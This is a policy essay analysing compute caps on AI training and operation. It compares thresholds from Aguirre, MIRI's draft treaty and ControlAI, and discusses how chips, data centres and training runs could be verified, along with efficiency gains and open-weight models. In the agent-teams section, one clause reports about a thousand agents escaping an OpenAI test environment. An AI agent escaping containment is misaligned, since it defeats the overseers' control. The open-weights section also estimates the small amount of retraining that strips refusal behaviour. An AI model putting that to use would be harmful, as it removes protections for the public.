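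The drawback, as Aguirre concedes, is that these limits use computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Both proxies are imprecise. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run on public record, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein structures but poses little danger.

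### What counts toward the total

Aguirre's caps of $10^{27}$ FLOP in total and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second in operation need accounting rules, or a developer could split one large training run into ten and report each separately. For a given output, such as the answer to a question, his rules count every computation that could have changed the output by producing a different result. This set, which he calls the compute causal graph, includes the computation used to run the model, train it and prepare its data. If another model wrote some of the data, the computation behind that model counts too, back to the point where a person made a significant change to the material.

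| Case | What counts |
|---|---|
| A model trained on human-written data | The training run |
| A fine-tuned model (one trained further for a purpose) | The original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of its data |
| A distilled model (a small one trained on a larger one's output) | The training of both models |
| Several trial models, of which a person keeps one | Only the one kept |

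If a company trains a large model with $8\times10^{26}$ FLOP and distils it into a small one with another $10^{24}$, the small model counts as $8.01\times10^{26}$ FLOP, just under the cap. If the company instead distilled it from two models of $6\times10^{26}$ FLOP each, the small model would exceed the cap and be illegal, even if it could run on a laptop.

The exemption for discarded trials excludes a great deal of computation from the cap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The exemption applies only if a person rejected the trials. If an AI agent chose which model to keep, the rejected models would have influenced the result and would apparently count. A laboratory that automated its experiments would therefore reach the cap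 sooner than one whose researchers made the choices. That suits Aguirre's purpose, but it also gives the laboratory a reason to have someone approve the agent's choice without considering it.

Under a strict reading, the rules also count the computation used to generate any chatbot-written text that a developer collects from the web, unless a person has substantially changed it. No developer could trace all of that, so regulators would need a cut-off. Aguirre would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and later require cryptographic proof of the totals, which depends on security features in the chips.

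### A hundred thousand chips for four months

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the 16-bit precision often used for training. Aguirre's two caps therefore work out as

$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{15}}=100{,}000\ \text{chips},\qquad \frac{10^{27}}{10^{20}}=10^{7}\ \text{seconds}\approx 116\ \text{days}.$$

A cluster running at the speed limit would take about 116 days to use up the training allowance. Chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data, so at 40% utilisation the same cluster would take about 290 days. Aguirre would require companies to report models at a hundredth of each cap, which is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s running for the same 116 days.

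The largest companies now have far more hardware than this. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 five leading developers each used the equivalent of 615,000 to 1.74 million H100s. OpenAI had the most, and if it had put all its chips into one training run at 40% utilisation, it could have reached $10^{27}$ FLOP in about 17 days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. At that rate the site would reach Aguirre's cap in about two months. Cost no longer keeps the leading companies below the cap, so it would hold them back only if governments enforced it.

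It is less clear what the speed limit covers. OpenAI spent roughly half its computation in 2025 on serving users, and by the end of the year that half would have been nearly nine times the limit. Aguirre suggests approximating a model's speed by that of the whole cluster running it, which would make ChatGPT illegal. But his formal definition counts only computations that could affect a given output, and one customer's conversation normally has no effect on another's, so each conversation would be a separate system far below the limit. He probably intends the second reading, since he describes the limit as applying to a system of connected networks.

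### Three sets of thresholds

| Text | Training threshold | Rule above it | Hardware threshold | Rule above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Report to a regulator | $10^{18}$ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | Report to a regulator |
| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | Prohibited | $10^{20}$ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | Prohibited |
| ControlAI | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Training licence | $10^{17}$ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | Licence for the data centre |
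| Scher and colleagues | $10^{22}$ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited | None | None |

Aguirre's hardware thresholds apply to the speed of one AI system, ControlAI's to the capacity of a data centre or cloud provider, and MIRI's to any cluster of chips, whatever it is used for. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill and the EU's presumption of systemic risk also start at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

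The cap on training computation proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. They set it low because they think the harm from setting it too high would be enormous. They also want a margin for better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same computation. Aguirre's cap can be higher because he relies on licences and liability to regulate systems below it.

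MIRI's draft has a separate limit for models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments couldn't stop people from running the published models, so the draft would let people use them but forbid anyone to train them further with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could also approve exceptions, including for self-driving cars and medical technology, so a narrow system could exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP if the body approved it.

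### Why sixteen chips

The 16-chip limit makes sense only alongside the training limits. A group with 16 H100s in an uninspected warehouse could perform about $6.3\times10^{15}$ operations per second at 40% utilisation. More pessimistically, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

| Training run | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
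|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP (monitored) | 18 days | 7 days |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP (limit for retraining older models) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP (prohibited) | 5 years | 2 years |

The group could secretly carry out a training run that should have been monitored, but it would need years to train a prohibited model from scratch. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of a secret run because models trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

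The limit on retraining looks like the weak point. Under the pessimistic assumptions, the group could reach that limit in ten weeks. It would start from a published model, which might already be far more capable than anything the agreement would let people train. Scher and colleagues mention the possibility of lowering the limit on chips to 8, but that would only double the time.

They also chose 16 for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. A much lower limit would be hard to enforce, and a limit of 16 already covers a single GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of Nvidia's newer chips.

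### Where existing models fall

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for several models with the DeepSeek-R1 figure that Scher and colleagues cite. The AlphaFold figure is derived from Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Above MIRI's ban? | Above ControlAI's licence threshold? | Above Aguirre's cap? |
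|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | About $2\times10^{20}$ | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $4\times10^{24}$ | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 | $2.1\times10^{25}$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8\times10^{25}$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | $1.5\times10^{26}$ (speculative) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 | $4.6\times10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | $5\times10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes | No |

Aguirre's cap would not have stopped any of these models, even if it had been in force all along. ControlAI's proposal would have required a licence for five of them, and MIRI's ban would have stopped all except AlphaFold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 public models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP and another 22 that might have been. It has also projected about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027, so even a regulator that licensed only those would have a substantial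 workload.

The strongest models of late 2026 are missing from the table because developers often disclose too little for a reliable estimate. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used half the computation that Aguirre's cap would allow. If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year, they would have passed the cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP about five months later, and the companies certainly have enough chips for runs of that size. It is quite possible that the cap would now prohibit a model already on sale.

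Aguirre's top tier prohibits deploying such a model as well as training it, and has no exemption for older models, so the company would have to withdraw it. MIRI's draft would let people keep using it. Aguirre's proposal could therefore be more disruptive for existing customers, even though its cap is higher.

Outsiders can't determine how much computation was used to train a model by testing it. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates training computation from benchmark scores, but in tests on models with known totals, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was $4.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, while the true figure was $1.0\times10^{24}$. An inspector relying on benchmarks would have concluded that the model used more than four times MIRI's limit, when it was almost exactly at the limit. Regulators would need records from developers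 or from the chips.

### What could stay under a cap

Epoch AI's search found no biology model above $10^{25}$ FLOP. AlphaFold used about a fiftieth of the computation that would require monitoring under MIRI's draft. This benefits developers of narrow tools, but a model of AlphaFold's size designed to make viruses more dangerous would also be below every threshold. ControlAI's bans apply to models of any size and could cover some of these cases, but a regulator would have to learn of the model by some means other than its use of computing power.

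Caps also do little about gains made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text. In post-training, developers teach the model to solve problems, follow instructions and use tools. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less total computation than its predecessor because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Computation from both stages counts toward Aguirre's total, but a developer who uses the allowance more efficiently gets a better model for the same number of operations.

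Running a finished model for longer on a problem barely increases its total computation. If a model trained with $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP runs on one problem for a full day using 1,000 H100s, it adds about $9\times10^{22}$ FLOP, less than 0.02% of the total, and operates at 1% of the speed limit. Better scaffolds may not add any computation, and the setup that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 cost less to run.

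A team of agents is easier for the rules to cover, at least in principle. If copies of a model exchange messages, each can affect the others' output, so under Aguirre's definition their speeds add up. But many copies could fit under the limit. Producing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for each weight in use. For a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, chips with a combined peak of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, running at 10% utilisation, could produce about 50 million tokens per second, enough for a million agents each writing 50 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone can read. On the same assumptions, about 100 H100s could run a thousand agents, nearly as many as escaped from OpenAI's test environment in the summer of 2026.

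Operations per second are also becoming a worse measure of how much agent work hardware can do, because agents depend heavily on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a limit on operations per second had stayed the same that year, a system built from typical chips could have done almost 1.8 times as much agent work by the end of the year without exceeding it.

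### A backstop, and a possible alternative

Academic critics questioned the use of computing power as a proxy for risk well before most of these proposals appeared. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that computation thresholds, as governments then used them, were short-sighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote that training computation was the best available way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but that regulators should not use it alone to decide what a developer must do.

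ControlAI's training licence fits Heim and Koessler's advice fairly well, since exceeding $10^{25}$ FLOP leads to a review. Aguirre and MIRI propose flat bans, which do not fit that advice. Aguirre defends his cap as a "hard backstop" rather than a measure of risk. Regulators would judge systems below it by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the cap would limit the damage if those judgments were wrong. He thought it could probably still prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

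A cap meant as a backstop can be useful even if it misses some small, dangerous models. The specific limit is harder to defend. When Aguirre chose $10^{27}$ FLOP, no known model had used that much, and he said that a better understanding of how capability grows with computation might justify a different figure. Developers have since built far more capable models, perhaps without using much more computation than he allowed. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, but the agency would then have to judge capability, which the cap was supposed to avoid.

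Two leading developers are now discussing a proxy closer to capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, and lower is better for both. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants each company to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone.

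A model's pretraining loss, which measures its error in predicting text, reflects better methods as well as more computation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers loss to computation alone as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A regulator who counted only computing operations could have missed some of that change.

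In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), speaking for Anthropic, welcomes the idea of a loss limit but points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could stay within the limit and still turn the same base model into a much better agent. Loss would also be harder to police than computation. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, so an inspector comparing several companies would need access to every model and a common text that none had trained on.

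## How could anyone verify that a developer builds only tools?

An inspector would have to check both how much computation a developer uses and whether the result is a tool. Researchers have worked out in some detail how to check the computation, because it needs chips, buildings and electricity, which an inspector can count or measure. They have written far less about how to tell whether a training run is producing a tool or an agent, and both kinds of run might use the same chips for the same number of hours.

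### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues would first have every country locate its clusters above their 16-chip limit. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so large clusters need power lines visible even in public satellite images. The table combines their estimates with the power the chips alone would draw.

| H100s in the cluster | Power | Time to reach MIRI's training ban | Expected registration |
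|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Second year |

The most dangerous clusters are therefore the easiest to find. For the smaller ones, officials would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who install cooling and wiring. The treaty text gives countries only 120 days to register everything, so by its drafters' estimate the smallest clusters would miss that deadline. Sales records also miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

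Outsiders already do some of this work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* is an open database built from satellite images and building permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images of building sites sometimes contradict companies' announcements about them. Both projects cover very large sites, where a government would need the least help.

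New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and sale, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large, fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

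The chips would then have to stay in declared data centres. Companies would still own them, and most large sites could remain where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger centre and use it remotely. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days.

### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a similar arrangement. In the scenario, subtitled "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries would move their chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each would send auditors to the other's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

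In a country with the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. On the assumptions behind the table above, those chips could pass MIRI's training limit in about two hours and Aguirre's much higher cap in about 11 weeks. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it calculates that a secret project with such a small share of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the modelling of such projects as a current best guess. The 98.5% is also a forecast of how well a search would go, since no two governments have tried one.

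Whitesites would not restrict developers to tools either. Plan A would let companies train increasingly capable general systems at these sites, under a ceiling that both countries raise together. It would eventually use systems as capable as top human experts for research.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still determine whether they are running an existing model, which MIRI's draft allows, or training a large new one. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and chips training it together must repeatedly exchange updates of a similar size. A long answer to a user takes up well under a megabyte. Inspectors could therefore install slower cables, so that a data centre could still run models but could hardly train them.

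This contrast is probably weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. The attempts are inference, and the chips exchange updates only afterwards. Developers rely on reinforcement learning to produce good agents, so the training that matters most to a tool-only policy may be the hardest to recognise from network traffic.

Operators could also declare what they run, and an auditor could rerun a sample of it. If the declared model produced an answer, it should produce the same answer again when given the same input and settings. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to detect whether operators have changed their records before such a check. Devices called taps would sit on every wire into and out of the data centre and compute a hash, or short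 fingerprint, of everything that passed. The operator would keep the data, and an auditor could later demand any piece of it. An altered piece would no longer match its fingerprint.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that installing taps at a data centre's boundary would initially cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the building would be harder and would probably have to start with only part of it.

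These verification methods are still designs. In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concluded that countries could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A year later, Plan A estimated that the necessary monitoring technology was one to two years away. The estimates are compatible, but they also suggest that the technology will not get closer unless someone funds the work.

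### Inspectors and informants

Until the technology is ready, Scher and colleagues would station inspectors in data centres, with tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. If the inspectors couldn't establish what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. The US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

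The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. The treaty's Executive Council must authorise them by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but inspectors still could not enter the site. Scher and colleagues expect each country to keep using its own intelligence services as well, and the draft would forbid countries from interfering with one another's satellites.

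The draft also covers people, because a ban on some AI research cannot be enforced by counting chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on forbidden topics and keep track of where they went next. This may be feasible, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Anyone could report a violation anonymously and would be protected from retaliation, and countries would offer asylum to informants and their families. Confidentiality agreements that forbade such reports would be void.

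### Chips that report on themselves

Aguirre hopes the chips can eventually do much of the inspectors' work. Each chip would contain a private cryptographic key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. A "governor" would use these signatures to check and control what the chip does. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chip, but several governments could share the role, so a chip would need permission from more than one of them.

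To locate a chip, the governor sends it a message from a station whose position is known and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}=\frac{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}\times 0.01\ \text{s}}{2}=1{,}500\ \text{km}$$

away. This is a loose limit. A station in Taipei that got a reply in 10 milliseconds couldn't rule out that the chip was in Shanghai, about 700 km away, but a reply in 2 milliseconds would put it within 300 km. Several stations together can narrow the area further. Delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, never nearer, so the method is sound for as long as the key stays inside the chip.

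Aguirre lists four other features.

| Feature | What it does | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted connections | Lets a chip connect only to chips on a list, which limits the size of a cluster | Proposed, though inspectors could restrict the cabling now |
| Metered use | Lets a chip do a set amount of work before it needs new permission | IBM and Intel already sell processors with capacity that they unlock remotely |
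| Speed limit | Stops a model from running faster than a set rate | Proposed, and possible through limits on connections |
| Attested training | Proves which code, data and amount of computation produced a model | Under research |

In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that AI chips already had the hardware for a first version of such controls, which he compared to the features that lock a stolen phone. In November, Scher and colleagues were less confident. They wrote that the chips then in use had no firmware (built-in control software) for tracking, that owners could decline an update that added it, and that the chips' security would probably not withstand an attack by a state. Both accounts can be right, because a lock that deters a company afraid of fines may not stop an intelligence service. Scher and colleagues expected chips that could resist a state cheating in secret to take another two to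 five years.

### Evidence that a run is producing an agent

Attested training is the only one of Aguirre's features that provides information about what kind of system a developer is making, and someone still has to interpret the code and data. An inspector could draw on five kinds of evidence, all of which would require the developer to give up some secrecy.

| Evidence | What it would reveal | What it would expose |
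|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Whether the model practises answering questions or finishing long jobs | Collections of tasks that competitors could copy |
| Reward signals | Whether the model scores points for accuracy or for getting results | The developer's grading methods |
| Tool access in training | Which actions the model has practised | Unannounced products and business partners |
| Tests of the finished model | What it can do in a good scaffold | The abilities of an unreleased model |
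| Interviews with staff | What the developer intends to build | Potentially anything the staff know |

A company might say it is training a model to advise doctors. The model is learning to answer questions if its training tasks are case histories, each followed by a diagnosis, but it is learning to act as an agent if the tasks require it to log into a simulated hospital, order tests, wait for the results and prescribe drugs. The number of steps and the kinds of action in the tasks are better evidence of which it is learning than whether it uses a tool, because an adviser might reasonably run a program to calculate a dose.

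Reward signals help with doubtful cases. A developer could score the same hospital task on whether the model's advice was correct, or on whether the simulated patient recovered, whatever steps the model took. The second method rewards planning and acting much more strongly. When the grader is itself a model, as it often is, reading its code doesn't reveal what it rewards. An inspector could instead give the grader pairs of transcripts, one in which the system asks the doctor and one in which it acts alone, and see which scores higher. The developer wouldn't have to hand over the grader.

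Testing the finished model exposes the least confidential information about the developer's work, but it happens too late to prevent a forbidden training run. Staff may know about plans that aren't written down, but they may know only their own part of the project or fear losing their jobs if they speak up.

This evidence could show that a developer had deliberately trained an agent, but it could not rule out that a scaffold would turn a general model into one.

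Narrow systems are much easier to verify. A model that has learned from nothing but protein data will not be able to run a company's accounts, so an inspector needs only to confirm what the data contain. If a fraction $f$ of the training examples are not what the developer declared, an inspector who looks at $n$ random examples will miss all of them with probability

$$(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the training examples are undeclared, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about once in 23,000 inspections. If only 0.1% are undeclared, a sample of that size would miss them all 37% of the time, and the inspector would need about 5,000 examples to bring that below 1%. The sample also has to come from the data the developer used, and attested training would prove that it does.

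For general models, it may be more practical to verify what a data centre runs than what a developer has built. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes monitoring equipment that could be added to existing data centres to confirm that they run only approved models in approved scaffolds. A regulator could use this equipment to enforce different rules for different products built on the same model. The draft describes training as harder to verify than inference, and proposes relying on audits of finished models until better methods exist.

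The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also give inspectors nearly everything they needed to judge the training. Before a monitored run, a developer would have to disclose its code and data and get written consent from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors could later ask for copies of the partly trained model. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. The list is meant to exclude methods that make AI more capable, but the treaty's technical body could also leave out methods for training models on long tasks with tools.

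### What Anthropic let METR see

Companies have begun to give outsiders some access of this kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning.

METR looked more closely at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It investigated how much AI had sped up the company's research, not whether Anthropic trains agents, which the company does openly.

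Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers knew how much they had to take on trust.

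There is some reason to give METR that trust, because it used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A developer would presumably want to redact training tasks and grading methods for the same reason. A national regulator could handle this by giving its inspectors full access and publishing only their verdict. It wouldn't need a huge staff. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so a similar study of each of the 30 or so models that Epoch AI expected above $10^{26}$ FLOP by early 2027 would take roughly 18 person-years. Recruiting 18 people who understand the work and don't already have jobs at the laboratories might be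 harder than funding their salaries.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle between rival countries. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors from carrying data out of a training site, but it also requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives to both Washington and Beijing. An American company that won't publish evidence for fear of helping its competitors would hardly want to show its training code to Chinese officials. Losing such secrets would be tolerable under MIRI's rules, which would make many of them less valuable by ending the race to train larger models. Aguirre's rules would let companies keep competing below the cap, so their training methods would remain as valuable as they are now.

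## Would the limits survive open models and cheaper training?

Companies that compete below a cap on computation will look for ways to get more out of each operation, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. A cap also does nothing about models that people have already downloaded. These problems compound each other, because a published model is a good starting point that anyone can train further cheaply.

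### The same ability for fewer operations

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as the much older GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this and similar comparisons, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates that the computation needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

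Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year. If the requirement falls by a factor $r$ each year, a regulator who wants to hold ability constant must lower a cap $C_0$ after $t$ years to

$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{r^{t}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{10^{27}}{3^{5}}=\frac{10^{27}}{243}\approx 4\times10^{24}.$$

Within five years, then, Aguirre's cap would have to fall to roughly the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1. The result depends heavily on $r$.

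| Yearly fall in computation needed | Cap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $5\times10^{26}$ | $1.3\times10^{26}$ | $3\times10^{25}$ |
| 3-fold | $3\times10^{26}$ | $4\times10^{25}$ | $4\times10^{24}$ |
| 10-fold | $10^{26}$ | $10^{24}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| 50-fold | $2\times10^{25}$ | $8\times10^{21}$ | $3\times10^{18}$ |

A best guess published by Epoch AI is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Published estimates, including their error bars, run from 1.1 to 300. They rest on few data points, because developers seldom disclose how much computation they use for training, and none fully captures gains from post-training. If a regulator planned for threefold annual improvement and it turned out to be tenfold, the cap on training computation would be about 400 times too high after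 five years.

A cap might slow this erosion, because some improvements help much more in large training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3\times10^{16}$. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that some innovations have no benefit at small scales. Developers who couldn't build larger models would miss some of these gains.

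AI developers would still make progress if they couldn't use more computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is some evidence of how fast a cap would weaken if nobody could use more computation, although models this small probably benefit more from careful data selection than large ones do.

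Falling chip prices don't change a cap that counts operations, but they do increase the number of people who can afford to reach it. Suppose a dollar buys 30% more operations each year and the operations needed fall threefold. A training run that costs $500 million today would then cost

$$\frac{\$500\ \text{million}}{(3\times1.3)^5}\approx\$550{,}000$$

in five years. Limits on hardware would erode as well. To keep the same margin of safety, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to $16/3^3\approx0.6$ of an H100 after three years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

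### The break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen at about seven times the earlier rate since February 2026, which suggests that the figure of threefold a year may be out of date. But we can't calculate a new figure from this, because loss also falls when developers use more computation, and the published losses don't separate that effect from the effect of better methods.

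In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less alarming explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of computing power at nearly the same time. If so, the recent pace should slow again. But even averaged over the whole period since early 2024, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the older trend.

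There are other reasons for caution. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test text. Two broad indices of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note of 5 December in which METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use extra output when they work on a problem.

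Pretraining loss can also stay the same while models improve. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. An agency that lowered its cap according to pretraining loss alone would have left the cap unchanged despite this considerable improvement.

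It is probably more sensible to measure the erosion every year than to write a rate into law. The agency would need its own researchers to find out how cheaply someone could reach a given ability, which is the kind of work that MIRI wants to stop.

### A file that nobody can recall

When a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, every customer loses it at once. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. A recall would also have to find the models people have built from those copies. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) that developers have made more than 170,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

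Some safeguards never reach the person who downloads the file. A company can screen questions, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but only on its own servers. What remains is the model's trained habit of refusing certain requests, and further training can undo that. Suppose someone retrains a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time on 10,000 examples of compliant answers, each 1,000 tokens long. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total is

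$$6\times10^{11}\times10^{7}=6\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Sixteen H100s could do that in about 15 minutes. The computation required is less than a thousandth of the threshold for monitoring in MIRI's draft, so no limit on computation could realistically prevent it.

A developer who publishes the weights of a capable general model cannot keep it a tool, because anyone can write software that runs it in a loop as an agent. A narrow model is safer to publish in this respect, because a protein predictor run in a loop can still only make predictions about proteins.

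### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on a broad capability index, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

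Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders for years without clearly catching up. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Epoch AI's own index shows an average lag of four months since January. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which advocates open models, finds a lag of about 4.4 months on long agent tasks.

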